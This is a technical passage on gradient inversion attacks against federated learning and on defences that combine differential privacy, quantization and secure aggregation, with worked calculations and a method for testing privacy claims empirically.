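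Badiya and colleagues added noise to the gradients of low-rank adapters. With their extra position vectors, the average SSIM was 0.79 without a defence, 0.31 with noise of standard deviation 0.01, and 0.03 with 0.1. For an ordinary adapter, the scores were 0.34, 0.23 and 0.04. Clipping alone barely affected the stronger attack, which still scored 0.77, because the attack compares only the directions of gradients. They also combined noise with clipping, but clipped after adding the noise. This order gives no privacy guarantee because nothing limits the size of the gradient before the noise is added.

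### What failed and successful attacks can show

A successful attack can disprove a privacy claim, but a failed one leaves open whether a better attack would work. *Differential Privacy* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2025) reports both outcomes for the same attack. The attack recovered an MNIST digit from an unprotected gradient, but only noise from a model trained at ε = 8 with DP-SGD, the standard method of clipping gradients and adding noise. It worked as well on a model that used PDP-SGD as on the unprotected one, although PDP-SGD's designers claim that it provides differential privacy with less loss of accuracy.

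The successful attack on PDP-SGD has a simpler explanation than the one Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues suggested, which was that the method might satisfy the formal definition of differential privacy and still fail in practice. PDP-SGD does not satisfy the definition, because it adds a fixed penalty to the training loss and draws no random noise, so a given batch always produces the same gradient. The attack therefore exposed a false privacy claim. Its failure against DP-SGD is weaker evidence, since the attack often diverged or got stuck, and the researchers had to choose starting weights on which it worked.

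Yue and colleagues similarly concluded from their results that differential privacy may not protect attributes of the data such as pixels. They list ε values of 108.0, 15.2, 4.6, 1.9 and 1.0 for noise levels from −20 to 0 decibels. This order gives the noisiest updates the weakest guarantee, so the list is probably reversed, with ε = 1.0 at −20 decibels.

Even in the right order, these values cannot measure what a server learns from a whole upload. The following table shows how much noise is needed for a privacy guarantee that covers the whole upload. It assumes 15,000 weights, an update clipped to length 1, δ = 10⁻⁵, and a guarantee that holds when any update is replaced with any other.

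| Signal-to-noise ratio | Noise per weight (σ) | ε for one upload |
|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 0.008 | 31,000 |
| −20 dB | 0.08 | 400 |
| −40 dB | 0.8 | 13 |
| −60 dB | 8 | 0.9 |

At −20 decibels, the noise on a typical weight is ten times as large as the weight itself, but the server can combine 15,000 weights. A partly recognizable image at ε = 400 is consistent with differential privacy. The table also shows the gap between the noise that stopped iDLG and the noise that a strict guarantee requires. At noise levels between these two, nobody has proved a useful guarantee, and the protection depends on how good the attacks are.

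### What a bound on reconstruction adds

A privacy guarantee for the whole upload also limits reconstruction by any attack. For a success criterion chosen in advance, such as an LPIPS below 0.2, p is the highest chance that a server could succeed by guessing from what it already knows, without seeing the upload.

Now suppose the client sends an upload computed from some fixed dataset unrelated to its own. The server learns nothing from this upload, so its chance of success is still at most p. Switching back to the real dataset can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most exp(ε), plus δ. Therefore

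Pr[success] ≤ exp(ε) · p + δ.

If the secret is a random four-digit PIN, p is 1 in 10,000. The server's chance is then at most 0.03% for ε = 1 and 1.5% for ε = 5, ignoring δ. At ε = 10 the formula gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit.

For data that is harder to guess, the bound can be useful at a much larger ε. If p is 10⁻³⁰, the first term is about 2 × 10⁻¹³ even at ε = 40, and δ becomes the larger term. The same ε would hardly limit membership inference, where the server chooses between only two possibilities. A designer worried only about reconstruction may therefore need much less noise than one who also wants to hide membership.

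The hard part is choosing p. If a server has already narrowed a photo down to ten candidates, p = 0.1, and the bound no longer limits the server's success once ε reaches 2.3. A loose criterion for success also raises p, since an image generator trained on faces may produce an acceptable likeness by chance. Testers can estimate how often this happens by running the attack on uploads from unrelated clients and scoring the results against the target photo. This shows how much of an attack's apparent success comes from the generator, though it does not give the p of the best possible guesser.

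### Setting up the test

A tester should first run the attack on updates without noise or quantization. If it fails there, the tester needs another attack or an easier setting, such as one image per update, one local step and an untrained model. The tester can then use a grid of settings, for example:

- 32, 8, 4, 2 and 1 bits per weight
- no noise, and noise at 0, −10, −20, −30 and −40 decibels, plus the level the designer plans to use

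Every combination of bit width and noise level should use the same images and the same starting points for the attack. The column without noise shows the effect of quantization alone, and the 32-bit row shows the effect of noise alone. Unless the test includes both, a tester cannot tell whether quantization or noise stopped the attack, as in JoPEQ's 8-bit test.

The attacker in the test should have everything the real server has, including the quantizer's levels and range, the noise distribution, any scale factors, and every shared seed. The test should run the code clients will use, since a separate simulation may draw its noise correctly when the real client does not.

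The test should include examples with unusually large gradients, wrong labels, rare classes, or features that activate few neurons. The tester should report the worst cases and the share of examples the attack recovered, as well as the average.

A client that trains on the same photo in many rounds gives the server many noisy views of it. If the update stayed the same for a hundred rounds, averaging the uploads would improve the signal-to-noise ratio by 20 decibels. Updates normally change, but the server knows the model from every round and can search for one image that fits all the uploads. The formal privacy guarantee also weakens with each upload. In the example with 15,000 weights, a hundred uploads at −40 decibels have a combined ε of about 400, the same as one upload at −20 decibels. A test on a single upload could miss this added leakage.

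### Matching the attack to the noise and the quantizer

Most of the attacks above compare gradients by squared distance or by direction. A server that knows the noise and the quantizer can instead calculate how likely each candidate image is to produce the upload. Suppose a client adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and sends a level that covers all values from l to u. If a candidate image would give a gradient of g′ for this weight, the probability of that level is

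P = Φ((u − g′)/σ) − Φ((l − g′)/σ),

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The server adds up ln P over all the weights and searches for the image with the highest total.

For example, suppose σ is 1 and the client sends the level for values between 0.5 and 1. The probability of this level is 17.0% for a candidate with a gradient of 0.2 and 12.7% for one with a gradient of −0.2. One weight provides little evidence, but thousands of such differences can identify an image.

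The same formula covers the other schemes. For one-bit signs, a plus means the noisy value was above zero, so P is Φ(g′/σ). With a shared dither, the server shifts l and u by the known offset. Without noise, P is 1 inside the interval and 0 outside it, which gives the interval test that iDLG lacked. The search then has no slope to follow, so the tester can start with a larger σ and reduce it gradually.

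A server that knows the noise level can also use it to decide when to stop the attack. If an upload of d weights is noisy but not rounded, even the update computed from the true image differs from it by a squared distance of about dσ². An attack that gets well below this value has started to fit the noise. A tester could use this rule to stop the diffusion attack, instead of using the true photo to pick the best stopping point.

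The division attack needs a similar change. Dividing by a small bias gradient greatly magnifies the noise, so the server should rely mainly on neurons with large bias gradients. Bouros and Liavas weight each ratio by the square of its bias gradient when they estimate the mixtures, which they say is necessary when the gradients are noisy. They also found that the attacker can overestimate the batch size somewhat without losing much quality. This helps the attacker because noise hides the exact batch size, which a server can otherwise usually read from the gradient matrix.

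Suppose a client trains on one image, 1,000 neurons each have a bias gradient of 0.04, and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.04. One neuron's ratio is then useless, but a server that combines all the neurons and corrects for the known noise level can recover a mid-grey pixel to within about 5% of the brightness range. Stronger noise prevents this. If the whole update has length at most 1 and σ is 19.4, as in the earlier Gaussian example, the error is at least 19 times the brightness range, even if the server knows every true bias gradient.

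### Measuring a lower bound on ε

The results of a distinguishing test can be compared directly with ε, unlike reconstruction scores. The tester chooses two inputs, produces many uploads from each with fresh noise, and has an attacker guess which input each upload came from. Two updates of full clipping length that point in opposite directions are good inputs for testing the noise and quantization code for a client-level guarantee. The attacker can add up the uploaded values along one of these directions, or count the signs that match it if the client sends one bit per weight. For an example-level guarantee, the two inputs can be datasets with and without one unusual record.

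Let TPR be the share of uploads from the first input that the attacker correctly flags, and FPR the share from the second input that it wrongly flags. The definition of differential privacy requires TPR ≤ exp(ε) · FPR + δ, so

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

If the attacker flags 40% of the uploads from the first input and 5% of those from the second, and δ is close to zero, ε is at least ln 8, or about 2.1. The attack's average accuracy isn't enough to calculate this bound. These rates give an accuracy of 67.5%, but so do a true positive rate of 67.5% and a false positive rate of 32.5%, which show only that ε is at least 0.73.

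The tester also has to allow for chance. With 1,000 uploads from each input, a 95% confidence calculation lowers the bound from 2.1 to about 1.7. With 100 from each, it falls to about 1.0. The tester must choose the attacker's threshold on separate uploads, because choosing the best threshold for the uploads being tested would exaggerate the result.

Such a test could have exposed the problems in two of the schemes above. JoPEQ's theorem on coarse rounding allows a step size of 10 for ε = 1, with almost no local noise. For inputs of 1 and −1, a server with the shared seed should flag about 200 of 1,000 uploads from the first input and almost none from the second. If it flagged none from the second, the 95% lower bound on ε would be about 3.9, well above the claimed 1. With private rounding at 2 bits, inputs of 0.5 and −0.5 never produce the same level, so the attacker would be right every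 time. A test with 1,000 uploads from each input would show that ε is at least 5.6, although the paper states 10⁻⁶ per weight.

A lower bound of 5.6 on ε is also the highest the tester can prove with 1,000 uploads per input, even if the client adds no noise. To show that ε is at least 10, the tester needs about 81,000 uploads per input. This is practical when the test covers only the noise and quantization, but much less so when every trial requires training a model.

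The test gives only a lower bound on ε, so a low result does not show that ε is low. For correctly implemented Gaussian noise with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best possible attacker has a true positive rate of 8.4% at a false positive rate of 5%, which gives a lower bound of only 0.52.

If the tester knows that the noise is Gaussian and the upload is unrounded, the tester can infer more from the same rates. True and false positive rates of 40% and 5% then mean that the two inputs are 1.39 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an ε of about 6.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, rather than 2.1. A distance larger than the designer intended suggests a mistake in the clipping or the noise.

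## The accuracy cost of local noise, and how secure aggregation reduces it

Giving a whole upload a small ε takes noise far larger than the update itself, so the server must average many uploads to learn something useful. If the server sees only the sum of the uploads, each client can add much less noise for the same ε.

### What averaging does to the noise

Suppose K clients each add independent noise of variance σ² to every weight. The variances add, so the sum of the uploads has noise of variance Kσ². Dividing the sum by K divides the variance by K², so the noise in the average has variance σ²/K.

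With secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum of the clients' updates, so the noise only has to hide each client's contribution to that sum. Replacing one client's data changes the sum by at most 2C, the same bound as for that client's own upload, so a total noise variance of σ² is enough. Each client can add noise with variance σ²/K, which leaves a variance of σ²/K² in the average. The standard deviation of that noise is smaller than if each client added the full σ² by a factor of √K, or ten with 100 clients.

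For the earlier update of a million weights, clipped to length 1, σ was 19.4. With 100 clients, the noise in the average is 1.94 per weight if each client adds the full amount, and 0.194 if they split it. Both are large compared with a typical weight in the average, which is at most 0.001 even if all the clients agree. Reducing the noise to 0.001 takes 376 million clients with full local noise and 19,400 with split noise. Training can work with more noise than this because errors also cancel over rounds, but the gap between the two methods remains.

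Clients still need to add some noise. If each client takes one local step, the sum of their gradients is the gradient of one large batch, and the division attack can recover unusual images from it.

### Why secure aggregation needs integers

Secure aggregation usually hides each upload with random masks that cancel in the sum. Suppose two clients hold 5 and 6, agree on a secret random mask, which happens to be 13, and count modulo 16, so that 16 wraps around to 0. The first client adds the mask and sends 18 − 16 = 2. The second subtracts it and sends −7 + 16 = 9. The server adds 2 and 9 to get 11, the correct sum. Each message on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 15, so the server can't learn anything about a client's value from that client's message alone.

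Masking in secure aggregation depends on a finite set of numbers that wraps around. If a mask came from a limited range of ordinary numbers, masked values near the ends of the possible range would reveal information about the update. Floating-point rounding could also stop the masks from cancelling exactly. Clients therefore quantize their updates to integers before masking them.

The noise must also be integer-valued. If each client added Gaussian noise and then rounded, the server would receive a sum of rounded numbers, which it could not compute from the unrounded noisy sum, so the post-processing rule would not apply. The usual solution is to round first and then add integer noise whose total has a known distribution, although rounding before adding noise increases the sensitivity.

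The noisy sum must also fit within the modulus. If the 16 values stand for −7 to 8, a sum of 9 wraps around to −7. Each client must send enough bits for the whole range of the sum, because its masked number can fall anywhere in that range.

### The distributed discrete Gaussian

Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, put these pieces together. Each client does the following:

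1. It clips its update to length c and divides it by the step size.
2. It flips the signs of some entries, using a shared seed, and multiplies the result by a Walsh–Hadamard matrix. This rotation spreads the update evenly over the weights. For example, (1, 0, 0, 0) becomes four entries of 0.5 or −0.5.
3. It rounds each entry stochastically to an integer, and starts the rounding again if the rounded vector is too long.
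4. It adds discrete Gaussian noise from its own private randomness.
5. It reduces the result modulo m and passes it to the secure aggregation protocol.

The server reads the sum as a number between −m/2 and m/2, reverses the rotation and multiplies by the step size. The server is allowed to know the seed in step 2, because the privacy proof relies only on the noise in step 4.

A sum of discrete Gaussians is not exactly a discrete Gaussian, but it is very close to one if each client's noise is not much smaller than a step. When two clients each add noise with a variance of 3 squared steps, the logarithm of any probability differs from that of a discrete Gaussian by less than 10⁻¹². With a standard deviation of half a step, the paper's bound on the difference is about 0.42, which is too large to be useful for a model with a million weights. Splitting the noise among more clients means each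 adds less, so they may need smaller steps.

The number of bits needed depends mainly on the noise and the size of the model, and it falls when either is smaller. In the example with 100 clients, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 19.4 per weight, so covering four standard deviations on each side requires a range of about 155. With 18 bits, the step is about 0.0006. Rounding a million weights to this step can increase an update's length from 1 to about 1.05, so the noise has to be 5% stronger. With 16 bits, the steps are too coarse for the design to work. Rounding lengthens the update so much that the extra noise needs a wider range, which makes the steps coarser still.

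In tests by Kairouz and colleagues, 16 bits per value were enough to nearly match Gaussian noise added by a trusted server. With 12 bits, every run on a task of predicting tags for Stack Overflow posts failed to converge, except the one at ε = 15. The rotation also requires a vector whose length is a power of two, so padding increased that model's 5,000,500 weights to about 8.4 million values. At 16 bits per value, that is nearly 27 bits per original weight.

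For next-word prediction with 1,000 clients per round and 18 bits, the method again performed as well as central Gaussian noise. Its accuracy was about 25.2% when the total noise was 0.07 times the clipping length. That is very light noise, since ε was about 234 even at 0.3 times the clipping length, and about 10 at 0.5 times.

These values of ε assume that the adversary does not know which clients took part in each round. They do not apply to the server, which contacts the clients and so does know, as the paper acknowledges. With noise at 0.5 times the clipping length, ε against the server is about 11 for a client that takes part once and about 31 for one that takes part five times (for δ = 10⁻⁶ and removal of the client's data).

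### Dropouts and collusion

Split noise protects a client only if the other clients add their shares. If 30 of 100 clients drop out after the designer has fixed the shares, the standard deviation of the total noise falls by 16%. The effect is the same if 30 clients tell the server what noise they drew, because the server can subtract it.

The designer can allow for this by dividing σ² by the number of honest clients who are sure to finish. If that number is 60 out of 100, each client adds noise with variance σ²/60. When all 100 finish, the standard deviation of the noise in the average is 29% higher than necessary. The server can also replace missing noise before it publishes the model, but this protects clients only from outsiders, since the server knows the noise it added.

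A malicious server could invent 99 clients and put one real client among them. It could then subtract the invented uploads from the sum, leaving the real update with only its own small share of the noise. Secure aggregation with split noise therefore needs a way to check that the participants are real.

### Noise from three servers

*Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (Xu, Zheng and Hua, 2025) describes Clover, a system in which three servers run by separate organisations add the noise instead of the clients. Each client keeps only the largest entries of its update, clips the result, and splits every number into three random parts that add up to it. Each server gets two of the three parts, so no single server can read the update. The positions of the largest entries can also reveal private data, so the client hides them in a secret permutation. When the client keeps 1% of 100,000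 weights, it uploads about 8,000 numbers and four short seeds.

If the guarantee requires noise of variance σ²C², each of the three servers draws discrete Gaussian noise of half that variance and secret-shares it, for a total variance of 1.5σ²C². A curious server can subtract its own noise, but the other two servers' noise still has a combined variance of σ²C². The standard deviation of the total noise is 22% higher than with a single trusted server, however many clients take part or drop out.

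The design assumes that the servers do not collude and that at most one is malicious. Two colluding servers would hold all three parts of every number and could read each client's update without noise. To catch a server that draws the wrong noise, another server adds its own noise as a mask and a third tests the distribution of the total. Xu and colleagues use a 5% significance level for this test, so with one check per server, about one in seven rounds would fail even if every server were honest.

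### Clients with different quantizers

Masks cancel only if the clients use the same modulus, which is a problem when some clients can send more bits than others. An earlier scheme, HeteroSAg, groups clients by quantizer and aggregates segments of their updates within and between groups. With ten clients and five quantizers, some sums cover only two clients. *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation With Heterogeneous Client Quantization* points out that if one of the two drops out, the server sees a fifth of the other's update.

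Noise split among clients also gives less protection when the server can see partial sums. If ten clients each add a tenth of the required variance, the sum of two clients' updates has only a fifth of it. The designer would have to make each client's share large enough to protect the smallest group whose sum the server can see.

The 2026 paper proposes a protocol that reveals only the full sum. Each client places its quantized values on a circle from 0 to 1 and sends secret shares of them to every other client. The clients add the shares they receive and send the totals to the server. In a test on MNIST with ten clients, the protocol could tolerate four colluding clients and five dropouts. Its accuracy was similar to ordinary federated averaging's but fluctuated more.

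The protocol gives up the bandwidth savings of quantization. By the paper's formula, a client with 3-bit values in that test sends about 68 bits per weight in total, more than twice the size of an unquantized update. The protocol also requires Σ 1/Qₙ < 1, where Qₙ is client n's number of quantization levels. If 1,000 clients use the same number of levels, each needs more than 1,000 levels, or about 10 bits. The protocol adds no noise, so the full sum has no differential privacy guarantee.

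### One bit per weight with a local guarantee

*Compressed Private Aggregation for Scalable and Robust Federated Learning over Massive Networks* keeps the noise local and relies on many clients to average it out. Suppose the quantizer has four levels: −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. The client and the server use a shared seed to give each level a random sign, such as (+, −, +, −). If a client's weight rounds to 0.25, its correct sign is plus. The client uses private randomness to send the correct sign with probability exp(ε)/(1 + exp(ε)), which is 62% for ε = 0.5, and the opposite sign otherwise.

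The server knows the list of signs, so a plus counts as a weak vote for −0.75 and 0.25 and against the other two levels. Each client has a different list, so votes from many clients give an estimate of how many clients hold each level, and the server computes the mean from those estimates. (If exactly half the signs in each list are plus, the mean is too large by a fixed factor, 4/3 for these four levels, which the server can divide out.) To correct for the random flips at ε = 0.5, the server multiplies every vote by about 4.1, which multiplies its variance by about 17. The mean squared error of the average falls as 1/K, so the typical error falls only as 1/√K.

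In tests of a linear model on MNIST at ε = 0.5 per bit, the accuracies were:

| Clients | One bit per weight | Two bits per weight | One bit, no random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 59% | 60% |
| 100 | 81% | 83% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 86% | 87% |

Each client held five images, so adding clients also added training data. The accuracy lost to privacy is therefore the difference between the first and last columns, which shrinks from 11 points to 2 as the number of clients grows.

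The proof covers one bit in one round. The linear model has 7,850 weights, so a whole upload has an ε of 3,925. To lower that to 0.5, each client would have to flip each bit with a probability of about 49.998%, and about a billion clients would be needed to reduce the error in one averaged weight to the size of a quantization level. The scheme's accuracies show that averaging works at one bit, but not that the model would stay accurate under a strict guarantee for a client's whole dataset.

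Each client's guarantee is at least independent of the others. Dropouts make the average noisier but do not expose anyone.

### What Google has deployed

Google's *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning* (2023) describes a system that combines secure aggregation with noise from the clients. Google used it to train Smart Text Selection, an Android feature that predicts which text a user wants to select. Google called the system the first in federated learning to give all user data a formal privacy guarantee before an honest-but-curious server sees it. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) describes an effort to combine secure aggregation with differential privacy for keyboard models.

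Google has since moved towards trusted execution environments, areas of a server's hardware that the operator cannot read and that can prove to outsiders which program they are running. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) attributes the move to the "fragility and overhead" of the cryptographic approach. At that time, Gboard used the hardware mainly for analytics, such as finding words missing from its dictionary.

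By September 2026, Gboard was also training models this way. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that models now train faster and are more accurate at a smaller ε than under the previous system. The server can process collected data on whatever schedule gives the best privacy guarantee, regardless of which devices are online. The guarantee is central differential privacy, and outsiders can verify it.

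A central guarantee does not protect clients from the server if the trusted hardware fails. Xu and colleagues chose three servers over trusted hardware partly because of known side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing or memory use.

### Choosing between local and split noise

The choice depends on how much a client would lose if the server isolated its upload. The table uses the million-weight example with 10,000 clients in one round and δ = 10⁻⁵. It ignores rounding and assumes every client is honest and finishes the round.

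| Noise each client adds (σ) | Noise in the average | ε if the server sees only the sum | ε if the server isolates one upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.4 (full local noise) | 0.194 | 0.002 | 0.35 |
| 1.94 | 0.0194 | 0.03 | 4.5 |
| 0.194 (split noise) | 0.00194 | 0.35 | 96 |

Full local noise suits a designer who expects the server to cheat, cannot check that other clients are real, or has no secure aggregation protocol. It needs a very large number of clients or a small model. Each client can round its update after adding the noise, so uploads can be as small as a few bits per weight.

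Splitting the noise among clients suits rounds with thousands of authenticated clients, a predictable dropout rate and enough bandwidth for 16 to 18 bits per weight. If dropouts are common and independent organisations are willing to run servers, having the servers add the noise is more dependable.

The middle row combines the two methods. The designer first picks the largest ε that is acceptable if secure aggregation fails, sets each client's noise to match, and then calculates the stronger guarantee for the sum. With only 100 clients, this fallback requires no extra noise, because each client's share of the split noise is already 1.94.

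Ten hospitals could not hide their whole datasets this way, because even split noise would leave noise of 1.94 per weight in the average. They could protect single records instead. If each hospital averages the clipped gradients of 500 patients, the noise in the overall average falls to about 0.012 with full local noise and 0.004 with split noise.
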